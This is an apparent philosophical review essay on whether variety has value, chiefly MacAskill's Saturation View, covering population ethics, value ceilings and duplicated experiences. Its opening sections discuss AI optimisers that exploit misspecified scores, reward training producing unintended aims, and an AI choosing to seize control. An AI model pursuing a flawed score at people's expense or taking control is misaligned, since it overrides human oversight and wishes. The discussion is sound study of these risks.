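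*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how optimising a single reward can go wrong when the score gives a little credit to something that is useful only as a means. Suppose reaching a mountain's summit is worth 1,000 units, but a climber then needs about 10,000 days before she can do it again. In the long run, climbing earns about 0.1 units a day. If the score mistakenly awards one unit, a thousandth of the summit's value, for each day at base camp, the highest-scoring plan is to stay there for ever and never reach the summit.

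Grace also argues that a mistake in an AI's goals matters most if the AI takes over suddenly and its goals never change. If AI becomes part of the world gradually, people can keep modifying it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. Grace points out that corporations and political competition already push the world away from what people want, while laws and social pressure push back. An imperfect AI might be no worse than those forces, and the future it produced might still be wonderful, though short of the best.

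The model of omitted goods gives her some support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining by regularly replacing the score with one that covers whichever attributes currently matter most at the margin. This requires that the robot waste no resources and change the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the score. Another solution is to forbid the robot to change any attribute missing from the score, since every rise in a suitable score is then a real improvement. The museum's funders could do this by ruling that 16 people must always work on repairs. But they would first have to realise that they had left repairs out, and a civilisation that had forgotten to value variety might never notice that its score omitted it.

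### How hard the optimiser pushes

Turner thinks people often argue about whether value is fragile without saying what kind of system would act on the flawed goals. A maximiser looks for the outcome that scores highest. A milder optimiser that scores outcomes the same way might pick at random from those that score well, and could do much less damage.

If the museum's director moved only eight of the repairers, dividing them equally between the other jobs, the score would rise from 8 to about 8.9. Total value would fall by two per cent, from 12 to about 11.8. Moving the remaining eight would reduce total value by another 16 per cent of the original and raise the score by less than the first move did.

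*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that pursue a fixed score based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. This applies whether the designer writes the score by hand or trains it on human choices, so it counts against Grace's hope that learning from examples would be enough.

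They find that random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent one maximising an arbitrary score might rearrange the world to increase it. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

The objection concerns cases where pursuing an arbitrary score leads to almost no value. That is plausible for a score made up at random, but a score that measures bliss isn't arbitrary. Whether maximising it would be a catastrophe depends on how good a universe of repeated bliss would be, which the theorem can't establish.

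One can also accept that value is fragile without expecting an AI to take over. Carlsmith distinguishes what a superintelligence would do with the world from whether it would try to seize it. If seizing control were easy enough, an AI might do so even if a future run by humans would give it 99 per cent of what it wanted. If it were difficult, fragility could matter more, because an AI that saw almost no value in the human future would have less to lose by trying. Humans could also steer the future by a flawed score while keeping control of their machines. A government that measured everything by reported happiness, for example, might eliminate variety.

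### Being trained by reward and wanting it

Training an AI by reward makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. This doesn't determine what the system ends up aiming at, if it aims at anything, because several different aims can produce the same behaviour. The system therefore need not want as much reward as possible, although the name "reward" suggests that it will.

For example, an engineer trains a robot in an orchard where all the ripe apples are red, and the robot gets a reward for each ripe apple it picks. After training, it might aim at ripe apples, at red objects or at the reward itself. Its behaviour in that orchard would be the same whichever it aimed at, but if it aimed at red objects, it would not pick ripe green apples in another orchard.

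Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms reproduce, but people came to want sex for its own sake and still enjoy it when they use birth control. He explains boredom the same way. A taste for new things may have evolved because exploring was useful, but people now explore even when it has no other benefit.

A system trained to increase a measure of pleasure might not fill the universe with pleasure. It might pursue something nobody had thought of, and there is a chance it would value novelty, as people do. Yudkowsky's example of the mind without boredom illustrates what he thinks is wrong with having a certain goal, but it isn't a prediction of which goals a training method will produce.

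### Whether people want this kind of novelty

In the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson wondered whether Yudkowsky was describing a human taste or just his own. Hanson observed that plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. He thought they want a new car or another promotion for the status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Another reader replied that these people's lives probably do change from year to year, and that they would find life unbearable in a world almost as static as a video game.

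The two comments are compatible, since someone might want much less novelty than Yudkowsky does and still refuse to live the same day for ever. But Hanson's doubt is more serious for Yudkowsky than it would be for Moore. Moore thought some things would be good whatever anyone wanted, whereas Yudkowsky holds that the standard for judging the future exists only in human brains. If human brains value novelty mainly as a way to gain status, a future that replaced novelty with another source of status might lose little by Yudkowsky's standard.

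People also disagree about repetition. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends accept a future that repeats the best experiences over and over. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future built on these friends' values would lose almost everything worth having, much as one built on the paperclip-maker's values would. The friends might change their minds if they thought about it longer, but as Carlsmith points out, nobody has given a good reason to expect everyone to agree in the end.

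### What a hedonist can accept

A hedonist can accept nearly all of this reasoning, including that an optimiser will explore only while exploring raises its expected reward, and that it will sacrifice whatever its score omits. She would add that variety has no final value, so nothing is lost when the optimiser eliminates it. In the museum example, repairs were valuable by stipulation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise assume that the person cares about every attribute on the list. Their model shows what can happen when a score omits something good, but it can't show that variety is good.

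Yudkowsky's own example depends on a similar assumption. A mind without boredom keeps repeating an experience that would be well worth having once. Yudkowsky calls the resulting future dull, although the mind itself is never bored. That future is almost worthless only if nearly all the later repetitions add next to nothing. A quantitative hedonist thinks that each one adds as much as the first, so she could regard the same future as one of the best possible.

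A hedonist still has a reason to worry about small mistakes. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who disagree slightly about which pleasure is best and would each want to fill the universe with their own version. A civilisation that chose the wrong version might produce much less pleasure than it could have, and if it was wrong about which physical processes are conscious, it might produce none. A hedonist who wasn't sure of her theory might therefore delay committing every star to a single design, though she would have no reason to wait once she was sure.

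## The view that variety adds value to the world

A hedonist who finds no final value in variety disagrees with a long tradition in theology. Philosophers wondered why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would make ferns and worms as well as angels. One answer was that such a God would want many kinds of worthwhile being to exist, not only the best kind. The historian Arthur Lovejoy named this idea the principle of plenitude, and Forethought mentions discussions of it by Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz.

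Aquinas thought that an angel is better than a stone, but that a universe with both is better than a universe of angels alone. This doesn't isolate the value of variety, because a universe with both may contain more good things. Leibniz's example in the *Theodicy* (1710) keeps the number of things fixed. He thought it would be unreasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. But a reader can learn more from a thousand different books, so the example leaves open whether variety is good in itself.

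Franz Brentano, whose theory of value Chisholm (1986) expounds, held that two unlike goods are better together than two like ones, other things equal. Suppose that hearing a quartet and looking at a painting are equally good experiences. On Brentano's principle, having one of each is better than hearing the quartet twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* explains that Chisholm took one thing to be intrinsically better than another if anyone who contemplates just the two is required to prefer it. So to test Brentano's principle, a person has to contemplate both pairs and ask which preference is correct. A hedonist who does this may find no reason to prefer either pair.

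The principle is also hard to reconcile with another that Brentano accepted. *Brentano's Case for Optimism* (Dewalque, 2019) reports that Brentano explained how a good world can contain evil by assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. On that assumption, if each experience is worth 10, both pairs are worth 20. Brentano could keep his preference for the mixed pair only by allowing exceptions to this rule. He would also need to explain how much better the mixed pair is, and what happens when there are a trillion experiences instead of two.

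### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney developed the Saturation View to try to answer such questions with a formula. MacAskill published his draft on 24 April 2026. About two weeks later he wrote that their joint academic paper was still in preparation. An earlier version had suggested "similarity-based discounting", which he dropped because he thought it had serious problems.

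The draft begins by comparing two worlds with equally enormous populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and almost any two people differ greatly in their bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same events. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

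Two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite. Pareto is the principle that if the same people exist in two worlds, the world where someone is better off and nobody is worse off is better. Anonymity is the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose for simplicity that Variety contains only a painter at welfare level 100, a sailor at 98 and a botanist at 96.

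1. Raise the sailor and the botanist to 100, but let them go on sailing and studying plants. Call the result Variety*. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity contains three copies of the painter, all at 100. Variety* also contains three people at 100, so by Anonymity the two worlds are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore as good as a world that is better than Variety, so it is itself better than Variety.

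The proof works for any number of people, and it doesn't assume that welfare is pleasure or that we should add it up across people. Someone who ranks worlds by average welfare must prefer Homogeneity. An egalitarian must prefer it too, because everyone in Homogeneity is equally well off.

Advocates of variety can resist this proof by rejecting Anonymity alone, since they can accept that Variety* is better than Variety. But Pareto is a problem for them in a different case. Suppose everyone in a vast and varied population could become a painter at level 101. Everyone would be better off, but the world would lose its variety, and MacAskill has to allow that it might be worse overall. He therefore restricts both principles to comparisons in which the kinds of lives stay the same.

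A reader of Forethought's summary objected that the people in Homogeneity couldn't be so well off. If everyone is a copy of the painter, then the husband and friends she believes she has don't exist, and she is deceived about most of her life, which makes it much worse on many pluralist theories. Another reader suggested that the civilisation could copy whole communities instead, and didn't find it obvious that endless copies of an improved Earth would be worse than a more varied world. The proof still applies if we compare communities instead of people. But someone who objects to copies of the painter and not to copies of the Earth may have been objecting to her loneliness rather than to the lack of variety.

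### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill considers whether people prefer Variety only because variety helps them learn or serves as a hedge when they are unsure what is valuable. He accepts both advantages, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after accounting for them. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* puts much more weight on learning, arguing that variety creates value through discovery as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about.

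One can try to remove these advantages by supposing that both worlds have already ended, so that nobody will learn anything more from either. The hedge is harder to remove, because a reader who is told that the painter's life is the best one may still doubt it while comparing the worlds. MacAskill's reply therefore persuades mainly those who already share his reaction, and he offers four arguments to support it.

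MacAskill first asks the reader to imagine a moment of love or creative insight so wonderful that people would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. A civilisation never produces this moment, because it uses its resources to repeat, almost without end, another that is very slightly better and takes the same resources. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. Many readers will agree, but the example supports only a small amount of variety. A civilisation could produce every wonderful moment once and then repeat the best one for the rest of time, so that no wonderful moment was missing but the future was still almost entirely uniform.

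He next argues from what people want for themselves. He thinks that most people, given an extremely long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they knew they would never be bored. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare suggested judging an outcome by imagining that you will live through every life in it. To someone who did this, Homogeneity would be like one long life of repetition.

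MacAskill's argument from a varied life to a varied world carries some weight for people who think the boundaries between lives don't matter much. But those who choose the varied life may be looking forward to the delight of novelty, which *The reified referent* points out is already part of welfare. People also value constancy. Many would rather be married to one person for forty years than to forty people for a year each, and some want to keep the same religion all their lives. If wishes about a single life carry over to the whole world, a wish for one lifelong religion seems to favour a world in which everyone shares it. MacAskill needs a reason to carry over the taste for novelty but not the taste for constancy.

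The third argument concerns things that seem to have special value because they exist at all. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than doing so for the thousandth. MacAskill suggests the same may be true of experiences. Someone who thinks only welfare matters could then explain the value of the *David* by saying that it made a new type of experience possible.

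However, these examples are partly about history, and the formula MacAskill goes on to propose does not depend on which experience came first. It implies that a thousandth replica adds less value than a first, but not that the original is more valuable than the replicas. To support that further claim, he would need something like Cohen's view that we have reason to value a particular existing thing.

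Finally, MacAskill argues that accepting the value of variety helps solve several old problems in population ethics.

### How the Saturation View measures a world

On MacAskill's theory, good experiences light up a landscape of possible experiences, and a world is better if more of the landscape is bright. Forethought compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each point on the wheel represents a type of experience, defined by features such as mood, complexity and content. Joy might be in one region and awe in another. Similar types are close together, so changing the colour of a cup in the background of an experience barely moves it.

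Each experience sends current to the light above its own type and to the lights nearby. The amount of current depends on its welfare. Adding up all the current that reaches a point gives the intensity there. If experience i has welfare uᵢ and type tᵢ, the intensity at a point s is

I(s) = u₁ × k(t₁, s) + u₂ × k(t₂, s) + …

Here k is a number between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at the experience's own type, never rises with distance, and is 0 beyond the experience's reach.

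The saturation function f turns intensity into illumination, or brightness. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1, but each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before. The value of the world is then the total brightness of the landscape:

V = ∫ C(s) × f(I(s)) ds

C(s) is the most value that the point s can contribute, and the integral adds up the contributions of all the points, allowing for the size of each region. By default, MacAskill calculates the brightness of bad experiences separately and subtracts it.

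Under this theory, a second copy of an experience still adds value. MacAskill thinks f should be almost a straight line until the number of very similar experiences is huge, so two copies would be worth nearly twice as much as one. He also suggests that each experience should reach only a tiny part of the landscape. With both assumptions, the theory gives almost the same results as the total view for ordinary populations. The two views diverge when near-copies become so numerous that another adds much less than an experience from a dim region would. Because the value an experience adds depends on what else exists, the theory violates separability.

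Welfare is not part of an experience's type, which affects what the theory implies about inequality. One reader worried about a world where a billion people live equally good, ordinary lives. If that way of life is saturated, giving all new resources to one person, who could become the world's only tycoon, might be better than sharing them. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life becomes different in kind and not just happier. If variety stays the same, greater inequality never makes the world better.

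He prefers to apply the formula to experiences instead of whole lives, partly because of a similar problem. If lives were the units, a civilisation might have to help a person with a very unusual life before a worse-off person with a common one, even when it could help the worse-off person more. But two people with very different lives may both want relief from boredom or an evening with friends. If experiences are the units, these benefits count for much the same whoever receives them.

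### A model with nine cells

The draft illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience with substantial welfare (at least 0.01 units each), and the centre cell is for barely good experiences (less than 0.01 units). An experience in an outer cell divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A corner cell therefore lights four cells, and an edge cell lights six. Barely good experiences light only the centre. The saturation function is f(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75. Every cell counts equally, so the value of the world is the sum of the nine brightnesses.

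Suppose a civilisation can produce 60 units of welfare and puts them all in one edge cell. Each of the six cells within reach gets an intensity of 10 and a brightness of 10/11. The other three stay dark, so the world is worth 6 × 10/11, or about 5.45.

If the civilisation instead puts 7.5 units in each of the eight outer cells, total welfare is still 60. Each corner experience adds 7.5/4 = 1.875 units to every cell it reaches, and each edge experience adds 7.5/6 = 1.25. A corner cell gets 1.875 from itself and 1.25 from each of the two edge cells beside it, for an intensity of 4.375. An edge cell gets 1.25 from itself, 1.875 from each of two corners and 1.25 from each of two other edge cells, for an intensity of 7.5. The centre gets 1.875 from each of the four corners and 1.25 from each of the four edge cells, for an intensity of 12.5. The brightnesses are about 0.814 for each corner, 0.882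 for each edge and 0.926 for the centre, for a total of about 7.71.

More welfare of the same type can't make up the difference. In this model, the value of welfare in one edge cell stays below 6 however much the civilisation puts there, while 20 units spread evenly over the outer cells are worth about 6.04.

Variety hardly matters when total welfare is very small. If the total is 0.08 units, a uniform world with all of it in one edge cell has a value of about 0.0789, and a world with 0.01 units in each outer cell has a value of about 0.0792. Two per cent more welfare would make the uniform world better. The tiny world behaves as the total view predicts, while in the large one some of the best cells are nearly full.

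The model makes variety matter much sooner than MacAskill intends. One edge type can reach two-thirds of the grid, whereas he thinks a realistic landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each type reaching a minute fraction of them. The shape of the grid also affects the results. A civilisation that repeated a corner experience could never exceed a value of 4, while one that repeated an edge experience with the same welfare could approach 6. In the full theory, too, the value of repeating an experience depends on how much of the landscape it reaches, so the landscape needs its own justification.

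### Blocking the Mere Addition Paradox

The Repugnant Conclusion, which McTaggart accepted and Parfit resisted, follows from principles that seem hard to deny. Parfit called this problem the Mere Addition Paradox. Suppose world A has ten people at wellbeing level 100, and a life at level 2 is barely worth living.

Now suppose the ten people rise to level 101 and 1,000 others are added at level 1. Everyone in A has gained and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the new world, A+, seems at least as good as A. The draft calls this principle Dominance Addition. A+ has 2,010 units of welfare among 1,010 people, an average of just under 2. In a third world, Z, the same 1,010 people are all at level 2. Z has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality, so it seems better than A+ by a principle called Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. It follows that Z is better than A, although lives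 in Z are barely worth living. With larger numbers, the same steps lead from any excellent world to one in which everyone's welfare is as close to zero as you like, but still positive.

MacAskill accepts versions of both principles that apply only when the types stay the same. These versions can still justify the step from A to A+, since the ten keep the types they had and the newcomers add something. But they can justify the step from A+ to Z only if everyone keeps the same types at very low welfare. MacAskill thinks some types, such as creative insight, can't occur at such a low level. Moving to Z would therefore remove those types, so the restricted principle wouldn't apply.

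In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences light only the centre cell, so any number of them together is worth less than 1. The world with 60 units of varied welfare is better, with a value of 7.71. A single experience in an edge cell with a welfare of 1.2 is also better, because it gives six cells a brightness of one-sixth each and is worth exactly 1.

This is a case of what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call superiority, and it raises the problem of breaks again. Enough experiences with 0.01 units of welfare can light the whole grid, while experiences with 0.0099 units are confined to the centre. The full theory can make this less abrupt by letting reach grow gradually with welfare. A sequence from excellent experiences to barely good ones would still contain a step at which no increase in numbers could preserve the value of some large, varied world. But this break can be the mild kind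 that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate with goods that add less and less value as their number grows.

### A ceiling on total value

No point can be brighter than 1, so the value of a world can't exceed the sum of all the C(s), which MacAskill assumes is finite. In the nine-cell model, the maximum value is 9.

A ceiling on value helps with a problem about risk. Without one, for any wonderful future and any tiny probability, some possible future is so good that having that probability of it is better than getting the wonderful one for certain. Philosophers call this implication fanaticism. With a ceiling, a sure outcome B is better than any gamble that otherwise yields nothing, provided the probability of winning is less than V(B) divided by the ceiling. For the varied world worth 7.71, the threshold is 7.71/9, or about 86 per cent, so a civilisation that could have that world for certain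 should refuse any gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a better future and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

A series of individually attractive bets can also lead to fanaticism. Each bet multiplies total welfare by ten but carries a one in 1,000 chance of leaving nothing. Each seems reasonable on its own, but someone who takes 50,000 of them has less than one chance in a billion trillion of ending up with anything. On the total view, every bet increases expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. On the Saturation View, the bets eventually stop being worthwhile. Starting from the varied world with 60 units of welfare, three tenfold increases that keep the same mix raise its value from 7.71 to 8.85, 8.985 and 8.9985, and each gain is worth the risk. A fourth would raise the value only to 8.99985, which is too small a gain to justify the risk, so a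 civilisation should take three bets and refuse the fourth.

MacAskill thinks this is a principled place to stop, because by then more welfare would mean only more of what is already abundant. But it also means that large benefits can add almost nothing. Once the model world has reached 8.9985, no amount of extra happiness can raise its value by more than 0.0016. If the world has contained no suffering so far, one new pain of 0.01 units in an edge cell lowers its value by about 0.01, so no benefit could outweigh that small pain. MacAskill accepts this result near the ceiling. He keeps the ordinary idea that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small harm when the benefit falls in a region that still has little welfare.

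A reader of the summary asked why there should be a limit. A logarithm also rises more and more slowly, but it has no limit. If we replace f(x) with the natural logarithm of x + 1, the varied world is still better than the uniform one, at about 17.9 against 14.4. But about 59 billion barely good experiences, each with 0.001 units of welfare, would now be as good as the varied world, and more would be better. The Repugnant Conclusion still follows, though only with much larger numbers. The claim that copies add less and less is therefore weaker than the claim that their value has a limit. MacAskill supports the limit with the judgment that no number of copies of one good thing could be better than some large and varied world, but someone can prefer Variety to Homogeneity without accepting that judgment.

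*Eigenism* (2026) also reaches a limit. It considers N flourishing members of a community and M barely happy strangers who have little distinctive history connecting them to it. The strangers' total contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M), which never reaches 1. If N is 1,000, the fraction is 0.5 for 1,000 strangers and 0.999 for 999,000. Their contribution has a ceiling because they are largely redundant, whereas MacAskill's ceiling depends on the landscape of experiences.

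### Whether barely good experiences cover little of the landscape

The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only under an assumption that MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. This assumption is that barely good experiences, in any number and arrangement, can't produce as much value as better experiences can.

Suppose each outer type in the nine-cell model could also occur in a faint form, with a welfare of 0.001 but the usual reach. Then 7,500 faint experiences of each type would supply 7.5 units per cell, and the world would again be worth 7.71. With 15,000 of each, it would be worth about 8.30. Adding more would bring its value as close to 9 as you like, so for any excellent world, some world of barely good experiences would be better. The Repugnant Conclusion would therefore return, even with the value of variety, the saturation function and the ceiling still in place.

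MacAskill openly defends the assumption mainly on the grounds that it gives the right result. He treats types, distance and reach as parts of a moral theory, and thinks our moral judgments should decide which differences count as valuable variety. Because the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant, he reasons that the variety in a world of barely good lives can't be worth much. He adds that, even apart from that conclusion, people would regret a future in which nothing was truly wonderful. As a commenter on Forethought's follow-up observes, choosing how to combine experiences into a total is itself a value judgment, and MacAskill makes it partly to avoid results he finds absurd.

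Adjusting a theory to fit considered judgments is reasonable, and most moral theories do it to some extent, but here it weakens his fourth argument for variety. He presents escaping the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to value variety, yet the escape depends on an assumption he adopts mainly because the conclusion is repugnant. Someone could value variety and still accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as long as the barely good lives were varied enough.

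He also offers two reasons that don't depend on disliking the conclusion. The first is that barely good experiences occupy a tiny part of the range of welfare, so they probably contain only a tiny part of the possible variety. This fits poorly with the rest of the theory, in which an experience's type doesn't include its welfare. A narrow range of welfare could contain a great many types, just as people who earn almost the same salary can do thousands of different jobs.

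The other reason is better. MacAskill doubts that creative insight, orgasm or a sense of the sublime can be barely pleasant, as a bicycle ride can. He sees no comparable set of experiences that are only ever barely good. If he is right, better experiences cover everything that barely good ones do, and more. The doubtful cases are barely good experiences that resemble great ones, such as solving an easy crossword clue or half hearing a quartet through a wall. If solving the clue is close to scientific insight on the landscape of experiences, barely good experiences cover much of that landscape, but if it is far away, they may not. It is hard to see how to measure the distance without first deciding how much each experience matters.

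The assumption is harder to defend when applied to whole lives. A reader of Forethought's summary pointed out that a life with many ups and downs could be barely good on balance and still contain great variety. Parfit called these rollercoaster lives. MacAskill could deny that they are varied in the way that matters, or he could apply the theory only to experiences and accept a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which everyone has such a life. He leans towards the second option and doesn't find this version repugnant. He is commissioning research into what most people think of it.

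When applied to experiences, the Saturation View could also rank Parfit's world of Muzak and potatoes in which each person has one of the best experiences once in a lifetime as close to the best possible. If the population is large enough and people's best moments differ, those moments could light nearly all of the landscape. This world would then rank above ten billion excellent lives if those lives left more of the landscape dim. Parfit found that ranking hard to believe.

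## Whether a copy of an experience is worth as much as the original

On the Saturation View, an experience adds less value to the world when many like it already exist. A hedonist thinks it should count in full, while someone else might think an exact copy adds nothing. This dispute is partly about value, but it may also be about how many experiences there are, since it isn't obvious that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences.

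### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two conscious brains that are identical atom for atom. Under the thesis he calls Duplication, they produce two separate streams of experience that feel exactly alike. Under Unification, both brains support a single stream. He leaves aside how many people there would be.

Bostrom thinks the answer has practical consequences. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing a person could be any less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. He adds that if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent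 an experience.

He also makes an argument about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a few observers will have faulty instruments and read 3.1. If Duplication is true, experiences of reading 2.7 are far more common, which helps explain why such a reading is good evidence. If Unification is true, each precise experience occurs once, however many brains have it. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be just as common, and it would be harder to explain how anyone learns from a measurement. This argument is especially useful because it doesn't rely on a moral judgment. Someone who thinks copies are worthless could suspect that the argument about pain assumes they have worth.

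Unification also makes experience depend oddly on distant events. A brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a thought experiment. Two identical brains lie on opposite sides of an operating table and receive the same inputs. Surgeons swap matching pieces, one pair at a time, until the brains have exchanged all their matter. If you were one of the brains, no single swap would move you across the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the story raises a puzzle about personal identity, but that at every moment there are two brains, each with its own experience.

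Suppose a conscious program runs on a computer, and an engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Bostrom holds that there are two streams of experience as soon as the insulation is in place, because each half could now respond separately to different inputs. If the insulation leaks, the number of experiences may lie between one and two. A computer with unreliable parts that happened to run the program correctly might produce 0.85 of an experience. The experience would feel no fainter, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

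If Bostrom is right, the total view implies that an engineer could double the value of a blissful computer by adding some insulation, although nobody inside would notice. The same operation on a computer in agony would create a second agony. Although doubling the value of bliss this way may seem absurd, it is harder to believe that a second agony wouldn't matter.

### What the second one adds

Someone who accepts Duplication can still deny that the second experience adds as much value as the first. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, imagines a cosmos that begins and eventually collapses, after which either nothing follows or exactly the same history happens once more. The repeat might add no value, as much value as the first run, or some value but less than the first, or it might make the whole worse than a single run.

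Schwitzgebel argues that the repeat adds something by describing a goldfish that swims round a ring-shaped pool and forgets each lap before the next. The fish enjoys every lap, though they are all the same. If someone stopped it and explained this, it would still want to see what was round the next bend. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right, and that stopping it would harm it even after an enormous number of laps.

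The example is convincing about the fish but is weaker evidence about the cosmos, because the fish already exists and loses something if it has to stop, whereas nobody loses anything if a second cosmos never begins. Schwitzgebel says only that the result follows if the analogy holds at that scale, and he allows that the first lap may be special. If the second lap is worth half as much as the first and every later lap is worth the same as the second, endless laps have infinite value. If each lap is worth half as much as the one before, their total value never exceeds twice that of the first. The goldfish example gives no reason to prefer either pattern, but MacAskill's argument requires the total value to have a limit.

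In a follow-up to his draft, Forethought's MacAskill contrasts the Saturation View with the total view combined with Unification. The table adds the total view combined with Duplication. Suppose a moment of bliss has a welfare of 1 and, on the Saturation View, n near-copies of it are together worth n/(1 + n/1,000,000), an illustrative formula with a ceiling of a million units. The last two rows show what each copy would add to a world that contained only the original.

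| What is added | Total view with Unification | Total view with Duplication | Saturation View with Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moment of bliss | 1 | 1 | 0.999999 |
| An exact copy | 0 | 1 | 0.999997 |
| A copy with one background colour changed | 1 | 1 | about 0.999997 |

Once nine million near-copies of an experience exist, another adds about 0.01 units of value on the Saturation View, whether it is exact or slightly altered. On the total view with Duplication, it still adds 1.

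Unification therefore gives very little support to variety. A civilisation that accepted it along with the total view would find the best experience and produce it over and over, changing only the shade of a cup each time. This isn't the kind of variety MacAskill wanted to protect when he tried to base his theory on Unification. A reader of Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post, *duplicating universe* (2015), noticed the same jump from no value for an exact copy to full value for an approximate one. Schwitzgebel agreed that it is hard to see how one minor difference could matter so much.

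One reader of Forethought's summary, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asked whether he had less moral worth than other people. Under the Saturation View, an original and its copy count equally, so neither twin's experiences are worth less than the other's. In the example, two identical moments are together worth 1.999996, so duplication reduces their combined value by four millionths.

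### An improvement that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks it obvious that Homogeneity, where everyone is a copy of the best-off person, is better than Variety, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. He asks what anyone could say to the person who loses out, since by hypothesis nobody benefits from the increased variety. He quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question to ask about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?" rather than how interesting it is to look at.

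The loss could be large. Suppose nine million units of a certain kind of bliss already exist, and Inês can spend an evening on more of it, which has a welfare of 100 for her, or on an odd new pastime, which has a welfare of 2. By the formula above, the bliss would add about 1 unit of value to the world and the pastime about 2, so the world is better if she has the evening that is far worse for her. Another reader gave a more extreme example, in which one person's first taste of an M&M outweighs perfect bliss for any number of people, as long as the bliss is common enough and nobody has ever tasted anything like an M&M.

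MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, so it is no surprise that individuals don't benefit. If the lack of benefit to individuals rules out his view, it also rules out any final value in art, knowledge or the natural environment apart from their effect on welfare. This is a good reply to a pluralist, who already believes in such values. But a hedonist accepts that these things have no such final value, and MacAskill hoped to persuade people who think only welfare matters.

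The strength of Thornley's objection also depends on whether the people affected already exist. If a civilisation is choosing whom to create, the botanist in the varied world probably wouldn't have existed in the uniform one, so she can't complain that she would have been better off as a painter. The variety still benefits nobody, but it doesn't have to make anyone worse off. The objection is stronger for Inês, who already exists and would be giving something up. MacAskill could say that her evening with the new pastime would make the world better and still deny that anyone may force it on her.

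### From one life to many

MacAskill's other reply to Thornley is that people already accept such losses within a life. Someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition makes some of her future moments worse than they could have been. At one of those moments, she might ask why she wasn't given the best experience instead. MacAskill thinks this complaint overlooks that her life as a whole is richer.

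When a lesser moment makes a life richer as a whole, the same person has both. She can remember last year's voyage while she learns the cello. But no one lives all the lives in a world, so a person whose lesser life makes the world richer may get nothing in return.

MacAskill answers that utilitarians don't usually give the boundaries between people this much importance. He uses John Broome's distinction between "disuniting" and "uniting" approaches. A disuniting approach counts each moment of experience separately, whoever has it, and leads most naturally to the total view. A uniting approach treats all beings as if they were parts of one person, which MacAskill suggests may be true morally speaking. What happens in one life can then affect the value of what happens in another.

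But doubts about the boundaries between people support either approach. If it makes no moral difference whether two moments belong to one person or to two, we could treat a world like a life, or treat a life like a world and count each of its moments separately. On the second option, variety within a life has no final value either. MacAskill has to rely on the judgment that people want varied lives for more than the pleasure of novelty.

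That judgment may depend partly on memory. Suppose a woman will live for a million evenings and forget each one completely before the next, so that she can never compare them or learn from them. She might still want them to differ, but probably less than if she could remember them. A world of separate minds is more like this life than a remembered one, since none of them can recall what the others experienced. The woman is also in much the same position as the goldfish, which Schwitzgebel thinks has good reason to want another identical lap.

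Bramble's view of repeated pleasures shows that someone can value variety within a life without valuing it across lives. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Bramble argues that a hedonist can hold this view because she need not value each pleasure solely in proportion to how pleasurable it is. She can also appeal to other facts about a person's experience, such as whether the pleasure is new to that person. By that standard, a woman's first coffee is no less valuable to her if a stranger has already enjoyed the same coffee.

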